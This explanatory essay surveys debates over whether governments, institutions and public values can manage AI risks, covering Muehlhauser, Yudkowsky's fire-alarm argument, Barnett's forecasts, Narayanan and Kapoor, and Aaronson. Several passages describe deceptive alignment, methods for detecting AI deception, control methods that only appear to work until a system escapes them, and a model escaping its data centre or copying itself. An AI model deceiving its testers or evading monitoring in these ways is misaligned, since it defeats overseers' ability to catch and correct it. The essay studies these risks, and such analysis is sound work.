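# Can Institutions and Public Values Be Trusted to Handle the Risks of AI?

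## The question and where it came from

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could do as much harm as a world war, or more. Many who accept this are still hopeful, often because they trust institutions, the lasting organisations and rules through which a society acts. They expect governments to pass laws, courts to hear cases, scientists and journalists to expose what companies hide, and voters to punish politicians who do nothing. Researchers worried about AI have argued since at least 2013 about whether this trust is justified.

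Four dangers come up most often. The most straightforward is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to design a virus or break into the computers that run a power grid. In misalignment, the system itself pursues aims or acts in ways that its makers and users did not intend. At the extreme, the misaligned system is a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.

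AI could concentrate power without malfunctioning, since a perfectly obedient system could give one company or government control over everyone else. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Mass loss of work would deprive people of their wages and of the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

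An institution may cope with one of these risks and be useless against another. Parliaments, for example, have long experience with unemployment but none with a machine more intelligent than their members. If the risk is concentration of power, the government itself may be the threat.

### Two claims that people run together

One claim is a prediction that existing institutions will respond well enough to the dangers of AI. The other is a principle that public values, meaning what the people of a society collectively want protected or promoted, should guide the response. Both sound like faith in democracy, which is probably why people confuse them.

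A person can trust institutions to manage the risks of AI without thinking that the public's values should guide them. She might expect expert regulators to manage AI about as well as such regulators manage aircraft, and think they will do it best with little involvement from voters. Someone else might want the public's values to settle the matter but have no confidence in the legislature, because he thinks the industry has captured it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came close to this second position in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022). He treated winning broad public support as almost a moral duty, but most feared a slow disaster that informed people see coming and cannot stop.

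The two claims also need different evidence. Institutions' track records help assess the prediction, while the principle needs a moral argument and a way to find out what the public values. If institutions fail, the public wasn't necessarily a bad guide, since its wishes may never have made it into the rules. And a perfectly responsive government could carry out foolish wishes.

### Trust, trustworthiness and hope

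The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* defines trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the party being trusted. Trust is justified when the person who trusts has good evidence, and well-grounded when the other party is trustworthy. Trust can have either quality without the other, since a careful person with good evidence can still be betrayed and a careless one can trust the right party by luck. A poll about confidence in Congress therefore measures an attitude and cannot show whether Congress would act.

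People trust someone to do a particular task, and being trustworthy requires at least the competence and willingness to do it. A regulator with no engineers lacks the competence to test an AI model. One whose officials hope for jobs in the industry may be able to test the model but unwilling to do so.

Philosophers disagree about whether the motive matters too. Russell Hardin held that self-interest is enough if the trusted party wants to keep the relationship going and so takes the other's interests into account. That seems right for many political purposes, since a senator who regulates AI only to keep her seat has still regulated it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an objection that also applies to politics. An employer who treats his staff decently for a bad reason can still neglect their interests when they won't notice. Politicians who act only to win re-election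 can likewise neglect dangers that voters cannot see, and much of the danger from AI is technical and hard to see.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) distinguishes hope from optimism. An optimist wants an outcome and thinks it more likely than not. On many accounts, a person who hopes for it need only want it, think it possible and engage with it emotionally, so it makes sense to hope for an unlikely cure. In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer compared complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child planning a treehouse, who needs wood, nails and some friends to help. "Institutions will handle AI" can express either kind of optimism, but the complacent kind gives people a reason to skip the work that might have made the statement true.

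### Six steps from danger to safety

For an institution to make people safer, roughly six things have to happen:

1. Someone sees the danger.
2. People with influence believe it.
3. Enough of them raise it as a political demand.
4. A legislature or regulator makes a rule.
5. Someone enforces the rule.
6. The rule works, in that the danger shrinks.

Societies get stuck at different points, and one is where people believe in a policy but there is no political demand for it. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety organisation, gives the example of organ donation. Countries that presume consent unless a person opts out have far more donors. At a meeting of prominent people from science, finance and politics, everyone agreed that other countries should copy the policy but never would, and then they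 moved on to another topic.

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) draws on the economist Alan Blinder's account of the 2008 financial crisis, in which the law left some practices unregulated and regulators poorly enforced the rules that did exist. Before that, senior officials had dismissed warnings from Brooksley Born, a US regulator, about excessive borrowing.

Completing all six steps is hard even when each is fairly likely to succeed. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of completing all six would be about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, it would be about 74 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out second attempts, such as when a bill fails one year and passes the next.

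Time limits second attempts. The response lag is the time from the first credible warning to a rule that reduces the danger in practice. The warning window is the time from the first clear warning to harm that nobody can undo. Institutions succeed if the lag is shorter than the window. They can improve their odds by starting before any harm occurs, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that only reacting to new technology has already proved inadequate. But it confines such foresight to futures that people can understand reasonably well from current knowledge.

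### Muehlhauser's question

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, posed the best-known version of the question in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He asked whether the world's leading decision-makers could manage human-level AI without the special efforts urged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. The danger then looked distant. In a poll he later cited, the most-cited living AI scientists gave 2050 as their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

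He had four reasons for concern. Otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many of those who had once believed AI was imminent had not worried much about safety. Elites had mishandled the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

Against these he set an argument for hope whose outline came from the researcher Carl Shulman, though neither man endorsed it in full. It has three premises:

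- If visible signals come before AI, elites will probably take safety measures. They did so for asteroids, they spend heavily on climate change, and self-interest favours caution about AI more than it favours cutting emissions.
- Visible signals probably will come first. New ideas usually take years of tinkering to pay off, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly.
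- If elites take safety measures, things will go fine. Leaders can find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and countries can overcome an arms race.

Muehlhauser was not much reassured. He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals at more than 10 per cent, which still leaves signals likely. His more serious doubts were that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that the measures they do take would probably fall short. Of the six steps, the argument for hope is strongest on seeing the danger and weak on all the steps after it.

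Readers questioned the claim about self-interest. One pointed out that whoever is cautious bears the losses (money, pride, the chance to publish first), while the harm from recklessness falls on everybody, the same problem as with climate change. Another asked whether AI would resemble chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments could ban cheaply, or carbon dioxide, which costs far more to cut.

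### The opinions he collected

Muehlhauser opened *Elites and AI* (2013) with his own answer, "probably not". The rest of the post collects opinions that he and two interns happened to come across, and he warned that they did not represent any particular group. They are a good guide to where people disagreed, but they cannot show how many people held each view.

One disagreement was over whether people would have enough warning to keep AI under control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected serious observers to see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and governments to grow more concerned as it approached. He also thought each control problem would follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so developers would learn as they went and have commercial reasons to keep their systems under control. But he thought people were very unlikely to keep control of the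 economy once humans became a negligible share of the workforce. The cryptographer Wei Dai largely accepted this picture of steady progress, but he expected control methods to appear to work until some system became intelligent enough to escape them. Elites would then scramble to slow development, probably too late.

Another disagreement was over incentives. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, observed that if AI kills everyone then nobody profits, which gives rivals a strong reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller thought the opposite, because an obedient superhuman AI would give its owner control of everything. Suppose the United States and China can each go slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. If China goes slowly, the United States gains by rushing and winning. If China rushes, the United States must rush too or lose. China reasons the same way, so both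 rush, although both would prefer that neither did. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but gave no reasons.

Salamon's point holds for a race that can end only in ruin. It weakens once the racers believe there is a prize to win, and Miller's argument requires only that they believe it. The 2014 essay from MIRI borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players left to themselves go without helmets for a slight edge, yet almost all would vote in a secret ballot for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A league can impose that rule, but nations have no league with the same authority, so they would have to build one.

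People also draw opposite conclusions from the historical record. Ken Taylor, a philosopher at Stanford, expected humanity to make a mess of AI because it makes a mess of everything. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought the dishonesty of nuclear politics was a bad sign, but was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was impressed that nations had used only two nuclear weapons in war while more than 10,000 existed. He added that AI threatens people now alive, so even leaders who don't care about the distant future have a motive to prevent disaster.

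MIRI then asked Sinick to look at past cases more closely. It published his preliminary results in September 2013, and they were less optimistic than his earlier opinion. He judged climate change a poor comparison, partly because its worst harms fall on poor countries and not on policy-makers. The financial crisis was a closer comparison because it hurt a very broad range of people, including many of the powerful, and they still failed to recognise the problem and coordinate. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would succeed with AI. "Small" seems fair, since the study was shallow and relied on one book.

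In his 2014 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser divided the question into how hard the problem is and how competent civilisation will be when it arrives, and said that a proper answer would take at least a book. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he was undecided about which precedent applied. The study of AI risk might be where CFC research was in 1980, with a manageable problem ahead, or where climate research was in 1975.

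### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Muehlhauser had thought visible signals likely, but Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they would not be enough. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They put students in a room to fill in questionnaires and let in smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 per cent of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who are also trying to look calm.

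According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm is not good evidence of fire, and smoke under a door is better evidence, but the alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would give no such signal before it existed, and that people would always be able to argue about the early signs.

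He argued, partly from history, that outsiders had little chance of seeing a breakthrough coming if the leading experts could not. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

Another part concerned AI milestones. When a computer beats the world chess champion, people learn about machines but also learn that chess was easier than it looked, so a sceptic can always say the task was easy. Yudkowsky predicted that near the end critics would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation, both of which AI systems now do.

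He also doubted that confident forecasts were based on any model. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked for the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. In his closing lines, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted, he gave readers a choice between acting without a clear signal and acting too late.

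The essay's most sweeping claim about institutions, which he called the law of continued failure, is that a system incompetent enough to fail massively and obviously will not behave sensibly after the next shock. His reason was that a system able to learn from the shock would have avoided the mistake. The smoke experiment does not fit this claim well. Most people who were alone in the same room raised the alarm, so the students who kept still were not incompetent. They failed because of their situation, and changing it could and would fix the failure. Some governments may be like the students and others like the hopeless system, and the essay gives no test for telling them apart.

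Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed the fire alarm analogy in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepted that people tend to be less cautious about risks when others are watching, but denied that real fire alarms work by creating common knowledge. People often ignore them, and in one experiment participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm sounded. She concluded that whether there is a single decisive alarm matters less than Yudkowsky supposed. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that governments and the public were already responding while AI was still relatively harmless.

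## The case that societies will respond to the risks

In most stories about an AI catastrophe, governments and voters do very little, and the world survives only if a small group of safety researchers achieves something extraordinary. In a November 2023 essay, Barnett called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and thought writers usually made it without noticing.

In 2022, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published a story about the coming decades. In it, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets both events as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, a researcher who commented on the story, found it implausible that the public would forget so quickly. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to worse ones, but would be far more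 frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

Barnett thought events had supported Schubert. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety (his successor later revoked it), Britain hosted an international summit, Congress held a hearing on AI risk, and leading scientists signed a statement warning of extinction. AI had barely affected the economy by then. Barnett reasoned that if governments reacted this much to a fairly harmless technology, they would react more strongly as it grew more powerful. He also thought that impressive new language models had prompted the reaction more than any push from people already worried about AI. If he was right, much of the response would have come without that push.

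The older pessimism made sense given what the pessimists expected. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team has some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and it surpasses everyone within weeks or hours. Nobody regulates it, because there is nothing to see until the last moment. Instead, companies now sell each new system to the public.

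Barnett gave three reasons to expect serious regulation:

- People think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts.
- AI will improve noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate its failures and study them.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

The second reason matters most, because without visible progress the experts would have nothing to show and the public would have nothing to react to. It resembles Muehlhauser's premise that visible signals would come first, but Barnett could point to actual signals and to governments reacting to them. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because although nearly everyone wants to survive, people also want cheap energy, jobs and victory over rival countries, and politicians have to choose among these.

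Marcel D, a commenter on the essay, asked how often this kind of political talk has led to real action. The commenter worried that governments would delay action, weaken it or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. The essay gives no such figure, and apart from Biden's order, most of the events it lists were talk.

### A forecast about deception

Barnett made one prediction precise enough to check. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that could withstand deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power.

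Barnett disagreed, putting the chance at 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, or alter its internal numbers to get it "drunk" and then question it. A second model could act as a lie detector. Researchers could search the network for hidden motives, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others. He didn't claim any of these methods was foolproof, but he expected regulators to adapt as evidence built up about how hard deception is to catch.

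Barnett's forecast has about eight years left to run. California lawmakers have already addressed deception by AI models in Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) must publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. The state must set up a way to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds, including a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This is a step towards what Barnett forecast. But reporting known deception is easier than looking for it, and if a model deceives well enough, nobody will know there is an incident to report.

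Forecasters disagree about what will follow. In early 2026 traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put an 82 per cent chance on the US having rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035, near the top of Barnett's range. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a Manifold market on whether the United States would try to make it illegal for leading companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities, resolved to no. In June 2026 traders on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) gave a 35 per cent chance of a binding federal law or rule on the most capable models by the end of the year.

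The rival forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, which asks whether the United States will, before 2035, require accredited bodies to check certain AI systems for the risk of a global catastrophe. In June 2026 its forecasters put the chance at 45 per cent, down from 60 per cent in October 2024. The stricter wording explains some of the gap with Manifold, but probably not all of it. Manifold's traders gave an 82 per cent chance to testing requirements for frontier models by 2028, while Metaculus forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance to mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029. Neither site's estimates deserve much weight, because the crowds are small (34 people on the accredited-bodies question) and so far apart.

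One reader of Barnett's essay bet that his forecast would come true but still thought it likely that deceptive alignment would remain mostly unsolved in 2035. These views are compatible because the forecast covers only making a rule, the fourth of the six steps from danger to safety. Someone must still enforce the rule and find that it works. The same reader pointed out that the market cannot test whether regulation would come without campaigners, since they are already active. Barnett replied that there was little value in predicting a world without them, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is reasonable, but his advice to worry less about whether regulation happens depends on the untested claim that it would come without them.

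### Fear of bad rules

Barnett thought things could still go wrong. Governments might act aggressively but do little to prevent extinction because they had designed the rules badly. The alignment problem might also be so hard that no normal amount of regulation could solve it, though he saw no strong evidence for this. He singled out the long-term drift of AI systems' values away from human ones as a problem that societies might not solve by default.

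He worried more about hasty rules than about indifference. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 as a prompt response to new technology, with strong support from both parties. The act made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted material, even for people who did not infringe the copyright. Some critics say this discouraged cryptography research worldwide and so made computer systems less secure, with only a small effect on copying.

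For this reason Barnett preferred cautious, expert-guided policy to broad public campaigning. Of the two claims that people conflate, he makes the prediction about institutions and shows little interest in the principle about public values. He expected rules to grow stricter as popular fear of losing control of AI grew. Much of his forecast therefore depends on public alarm, which is in some tension with his not wanting campaigners to add to it.

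In April 2024, Barnett (2024) wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that societies overregulate technology so often that he struggled to name one that was clearly underregulated. He still expected a strong response to AI, but now saw this as a reason not to push for more, since extra pressure would probably make the rules stricter than is best. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied by suggesting synthetic biology, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) and AI itself. He estimated a chance of around 3 per cent that someone would create an AI that year able to speed up AI research tenfold, and thought the danger of foreign theft alone justified strict security rules.

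In 2025 Fortune reported that Barnett would join Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. That October, in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. They argued that societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They concluded that people should hasten the automation of all jobs, largely for the sake of medical cures and abundance. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett added the condition that developers pair faster progress with adequate safety measures.

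On Barnett's later view, societies can make AI safer while they build it, but they cannot decline to build it. This is a narrower hope than the 2023 essay offered. Institutions could still make AI safe if ordinary regulation and repair were enough, but not if safety required giving up some kind of AI permanently.

Some researchers expect people to fix problems with AI as they appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that engineers will get only one try, because they must solve alignment before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is a long stretch between a powerless system and an all-powerful one. Microsoft is somewhere in that stretch, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time there too, while people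 observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI did with its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. This works for faults that people notice in time, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry about control methods that only appear to work.

### AI at the speed of organisations

Barnett is hopeful because he thinks people will see the danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are hopeful for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society slowly enough for people to adapt. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

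Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and firms decide to use the products. Finally, use spreads through the economy, which requires firms, habits and sometimes laws to change. A breakthrough can transform the first stage very quickly without changing the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks come mostly from use, so they expect large effects to take decades even if research speeds up.

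AI use spreads most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, and give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly detected the treatment instead of the disease. The example shows why caution is wise, but hospitals were already using the tool before anyone caught the fault.

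Elsewhere, AI adoption is limited by how fast organisations can change. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI systems also take time to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

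AI's slow spread gives regulators time to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators used that time well with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. This pattern fits their view that regulation can end a race to cut corners by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But it comes from only a handful of companies, and Tesla, which was also aggressive, was still in business and facing lawsuits when they wrote.

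They also give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies use AI to choose what each person sees, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on it more. Regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault, but researchers still argue about what social media does to its users. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media, so the case that societies will respond is much stronger for harms that people can trace to their cause.

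Narayanan and Kapoor are more dismissive of misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Deceptive alignment is a direct problem for this argument, because a deceptive system would pass those early trials. They treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but the paperclip example does not show that they are.

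### Competition and attackers

Barnett and his co-founders reject the idea that people will stay in the loop. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and his colleagues think AI that merely assists workers will lose to AI that replaces them, and that a country that holds back will fall far behind. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts instead that human work will increasingly consist of controlling AI, but if people are the bottleneck, competitors have a strong reason to remove them.

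Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. But they list other forms of control that cost less, such as audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They also expect the market to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The market argument is a good one while AI is unreliable. As systems make fewer mistakes, though, firms will save money by supervising them less, and the harm from a rare disaster may fall on someone else. Regulators would then have to make firms control their AI, because the market no longer would.

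Slow adoption also mainly restrains those who have something to lose from mistakes. A hospital must retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it relies on a new tool, but a criminal can start using it immediately. An AI that escaped and copied itself would not have to wait for firms to reorganise either. The essay acknowledges that such an escape is possible and discusses misuse at length, and its main answer to both is to strengthen the potential targets.

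Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, whatever caused it. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the purpose is marketing or theft, so training a model to refuse does little good. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons, and they expect cybersecurity defenders to benefit from using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

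Most of their programme would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. They want a stronger free press, fairer labour markets, more technical experts in government, early warning systems, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition and openly released models, though they admit both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The opposite strategy, nonproliferation, keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They object that the knowledge is already widespread, that enforcement would have to grow harsher as AI became cheaper to build, and that a flaw in one dominant model would spread to everything built on it.

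The two strategies conflict, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a compromise between them probably won't work. Fear of superintelligence is a reason to concentrate control over AI, while fear of the abuse of power is a reason to disperse it. They favor dispersing it cautiously and staying ready to change course. Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires spending before the harm arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves repeat the old complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics.

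It also excludes military AI, where races between countries are most likely, and acknowledges that regulators could act too late if adoption is very rapid. It describes slow regulation as a problem even at the present pace.

### Institutions that steady and need repair

By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more stress on how far AI might change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and set out its outlook in four theses:

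- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in AI itself.
- Institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
- Society needs many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one and resilience the most neglected.

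Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a two-by-two chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They say many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view and therefore see slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to fit AI around existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few people do the same.

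When enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics on this, but they also ask how regulators could speed up testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They don't treat every delay as a safeguard, and they see resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a downside of defending the status quo.

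This is conditional optimism in Romer's sense. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions can help society through the change if people reform them and build up resilience, but they don't promise that anyone will. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because their argument relies on slow-changing organisations to hold AI back, and legislatures and regulators are organisations too. If they reform themselves as slowly as factories adopted electricity, the slowness that protects the public will also delay the reforms.

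The case would weaken considerably if AI began to automate AI research and so sped up its own progress, a process called recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues are testing for this because they want early warning if they are wrong. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

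## The case for governing AI by the public's values

Barnett expected governments to respond but wanted experts to steer them, and Kapoor and colleagues put their hope in reformed institutions. On either view, the public's main role is to worry enough that officials notice. Other writers want the public to do much more, with its values deciding which risks from AI a society accepts, how the benefits are shared, and perhaps whether anyone builds the most powerful systems.

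Their argument has three premises:

1. Most people are decent enough to want to prevent harm and share benefits.
2. Education and open information let them recognise credible warnings.
3. Elections, courts and a free press let them act on those warnings.

If all three premises are true, a society that follows its public's values will probably protect itself. Half of the first premise is easy to accept, since even a selfish person wants to avoid an engineered plague. The other half, sharing benefits, is harder to accept because the people who stand to gain most would have to give something up. The second premise requires only that voters can tell serious warnings from false ones, not that they know how a neural network works. Similarly, a patient who can't read a scan can still ask for a second opinion. The third premise is the earlier prediction about institutions. Someone who rejects it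 can conclude that the public needs better institutions.

Even a decent and well-informed public will make mistakes, so the case for following it also depends on who would decide instead. There are two reasons to prefer the public to a small group of engineers or officials. The practical reason is that many people notice harms and errors that a small group misses. The other is legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind other people. On this view, the people AI affects are owed a say in it. If a panel of experts reliably made better decisions than voters, the practical reason would favour the panel, but legitimacy would still favour the voters.

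### What a small group misses

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made the practical case by comparing AI companies to Soviet planners. They criticized the ambition to build autonomous machines that outperform people because they thought it puts money and decisions in very few hands. Microsoft, which employed some of them, had invested $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI to develop the language model GPT-3, with a staff of about 150. They estimated that the Soviet planning agency directed roughly as much investment per employee in 1975.

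Soviet planners could not see or act on all the details their plans required, so in practice other people made many of the decisions. Siddarth and colleagues think central control usually fails like this. Planners who hear little from people on the ground pursue whatever they can measure, and the measure drifts away from the goal, which is known as Goodhart's law. Social media companies, for instance, maximised clicks and other signs of engagement, which are easy to count but a poor guide even to whether customers are satisfied. Siddarth and colleagues say this contributed to a genocide in Myanmar through Facebook.

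A small group also builds its own values into what it makes, often without noticing. Siddarth and colleagues therefore wanted many approaches to technology, with the public helping to choose the goals. They pointed to Wikipedia and to Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* similarly argues for involving communities, because their local knowledge can make AI more effective and less harmful. It adds that organisers must think carefully about who takes part and which decisions the participants are making.

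The practical reason is convincing for harms that people experience directly. Someone whose loan application is wrongly rejected by an automated system knows something its designers may not. Workers can see which tasks their employer has handed to a machine. But nobody learns from daily life that a model behaves well only when it is being tested, or that it could help a terrorist design a virus. The public depends on specialists to detect those dangers, and its role is to decide how much risk is acceptable.

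### Who is owed a say

Legitimacy is a reason to govern AI by the public's values, regardless of who notices which problems. If a company takes a gamble that could kill or impoverish millions of people, those people can object that nobody asked them, even if the gamble turns out well.

Lazar and colleagues took this further than most by asking first whether a democratic majority anywhere favours creating very powerful AI. Companies sometimes invite the public to comment on the rules such a system should follow, but that assumes somebody will build it. Lazar and colleagues thought the future of AI was more fully under collective control than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, so it made sense to ask people what future they want before asking what they should fear. They also distrusted the industry leaders who had signed a statement about extinction that year, comparing them to people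 who profit from bringing fire and then expect the public to trust them as firefighters.

Sean Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, accepts that common objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, may not apply to government by AI. He still thinks such a government would be wrong because it would deny peoples the chance to achieve moral goals together. A country that abolished slavery after a long public struggle achieved something it would not have achieved by obeying a benevolent AI. This is a good reason to value self-government, but it seems a weak reason to accept a much higher chance of catastrophe, since a people that dies out can achieve nothing more.

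Legitimacy also raises the question of which public has a right to decide. American voters can regulate American companies, but those companies' products affect people in every country, most of whom can't vote in the United States. If everyone affected is owed a say, governing AI calls for some kind of international agreement, which is much harder to get than a national law.

### Aaronson's Reform position

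In a 2022 post, written about halfway through a year working on safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson divided AI safety into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches, labels he borrowed from Judaism. People in the Orthodox branch, which he associated with Yudkowsky and MIRI, believe that a few elite engineers will save or doom humanity. They see limited value in public outreach, because they think most people can't understand the problem and will have to be saved by others. People in the Reform branch, including Aaronson, think that AI is connected to everything else that threatens civilisation, such as war over Taiwan, and worry at least as much about bad people using AI as about AI acting on its own.

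He wrote that winning broad public support for one's preferred AI policy was "something close to a deontological imperative". Deontological theories hold that some duties apply even when breaking them would have better results. A strict deontologist, for example, won't torture an innocent child to save a city. Applied to AI, this means that safety researchers should win people over and not go around them, even when going around them looks quicker or safer.

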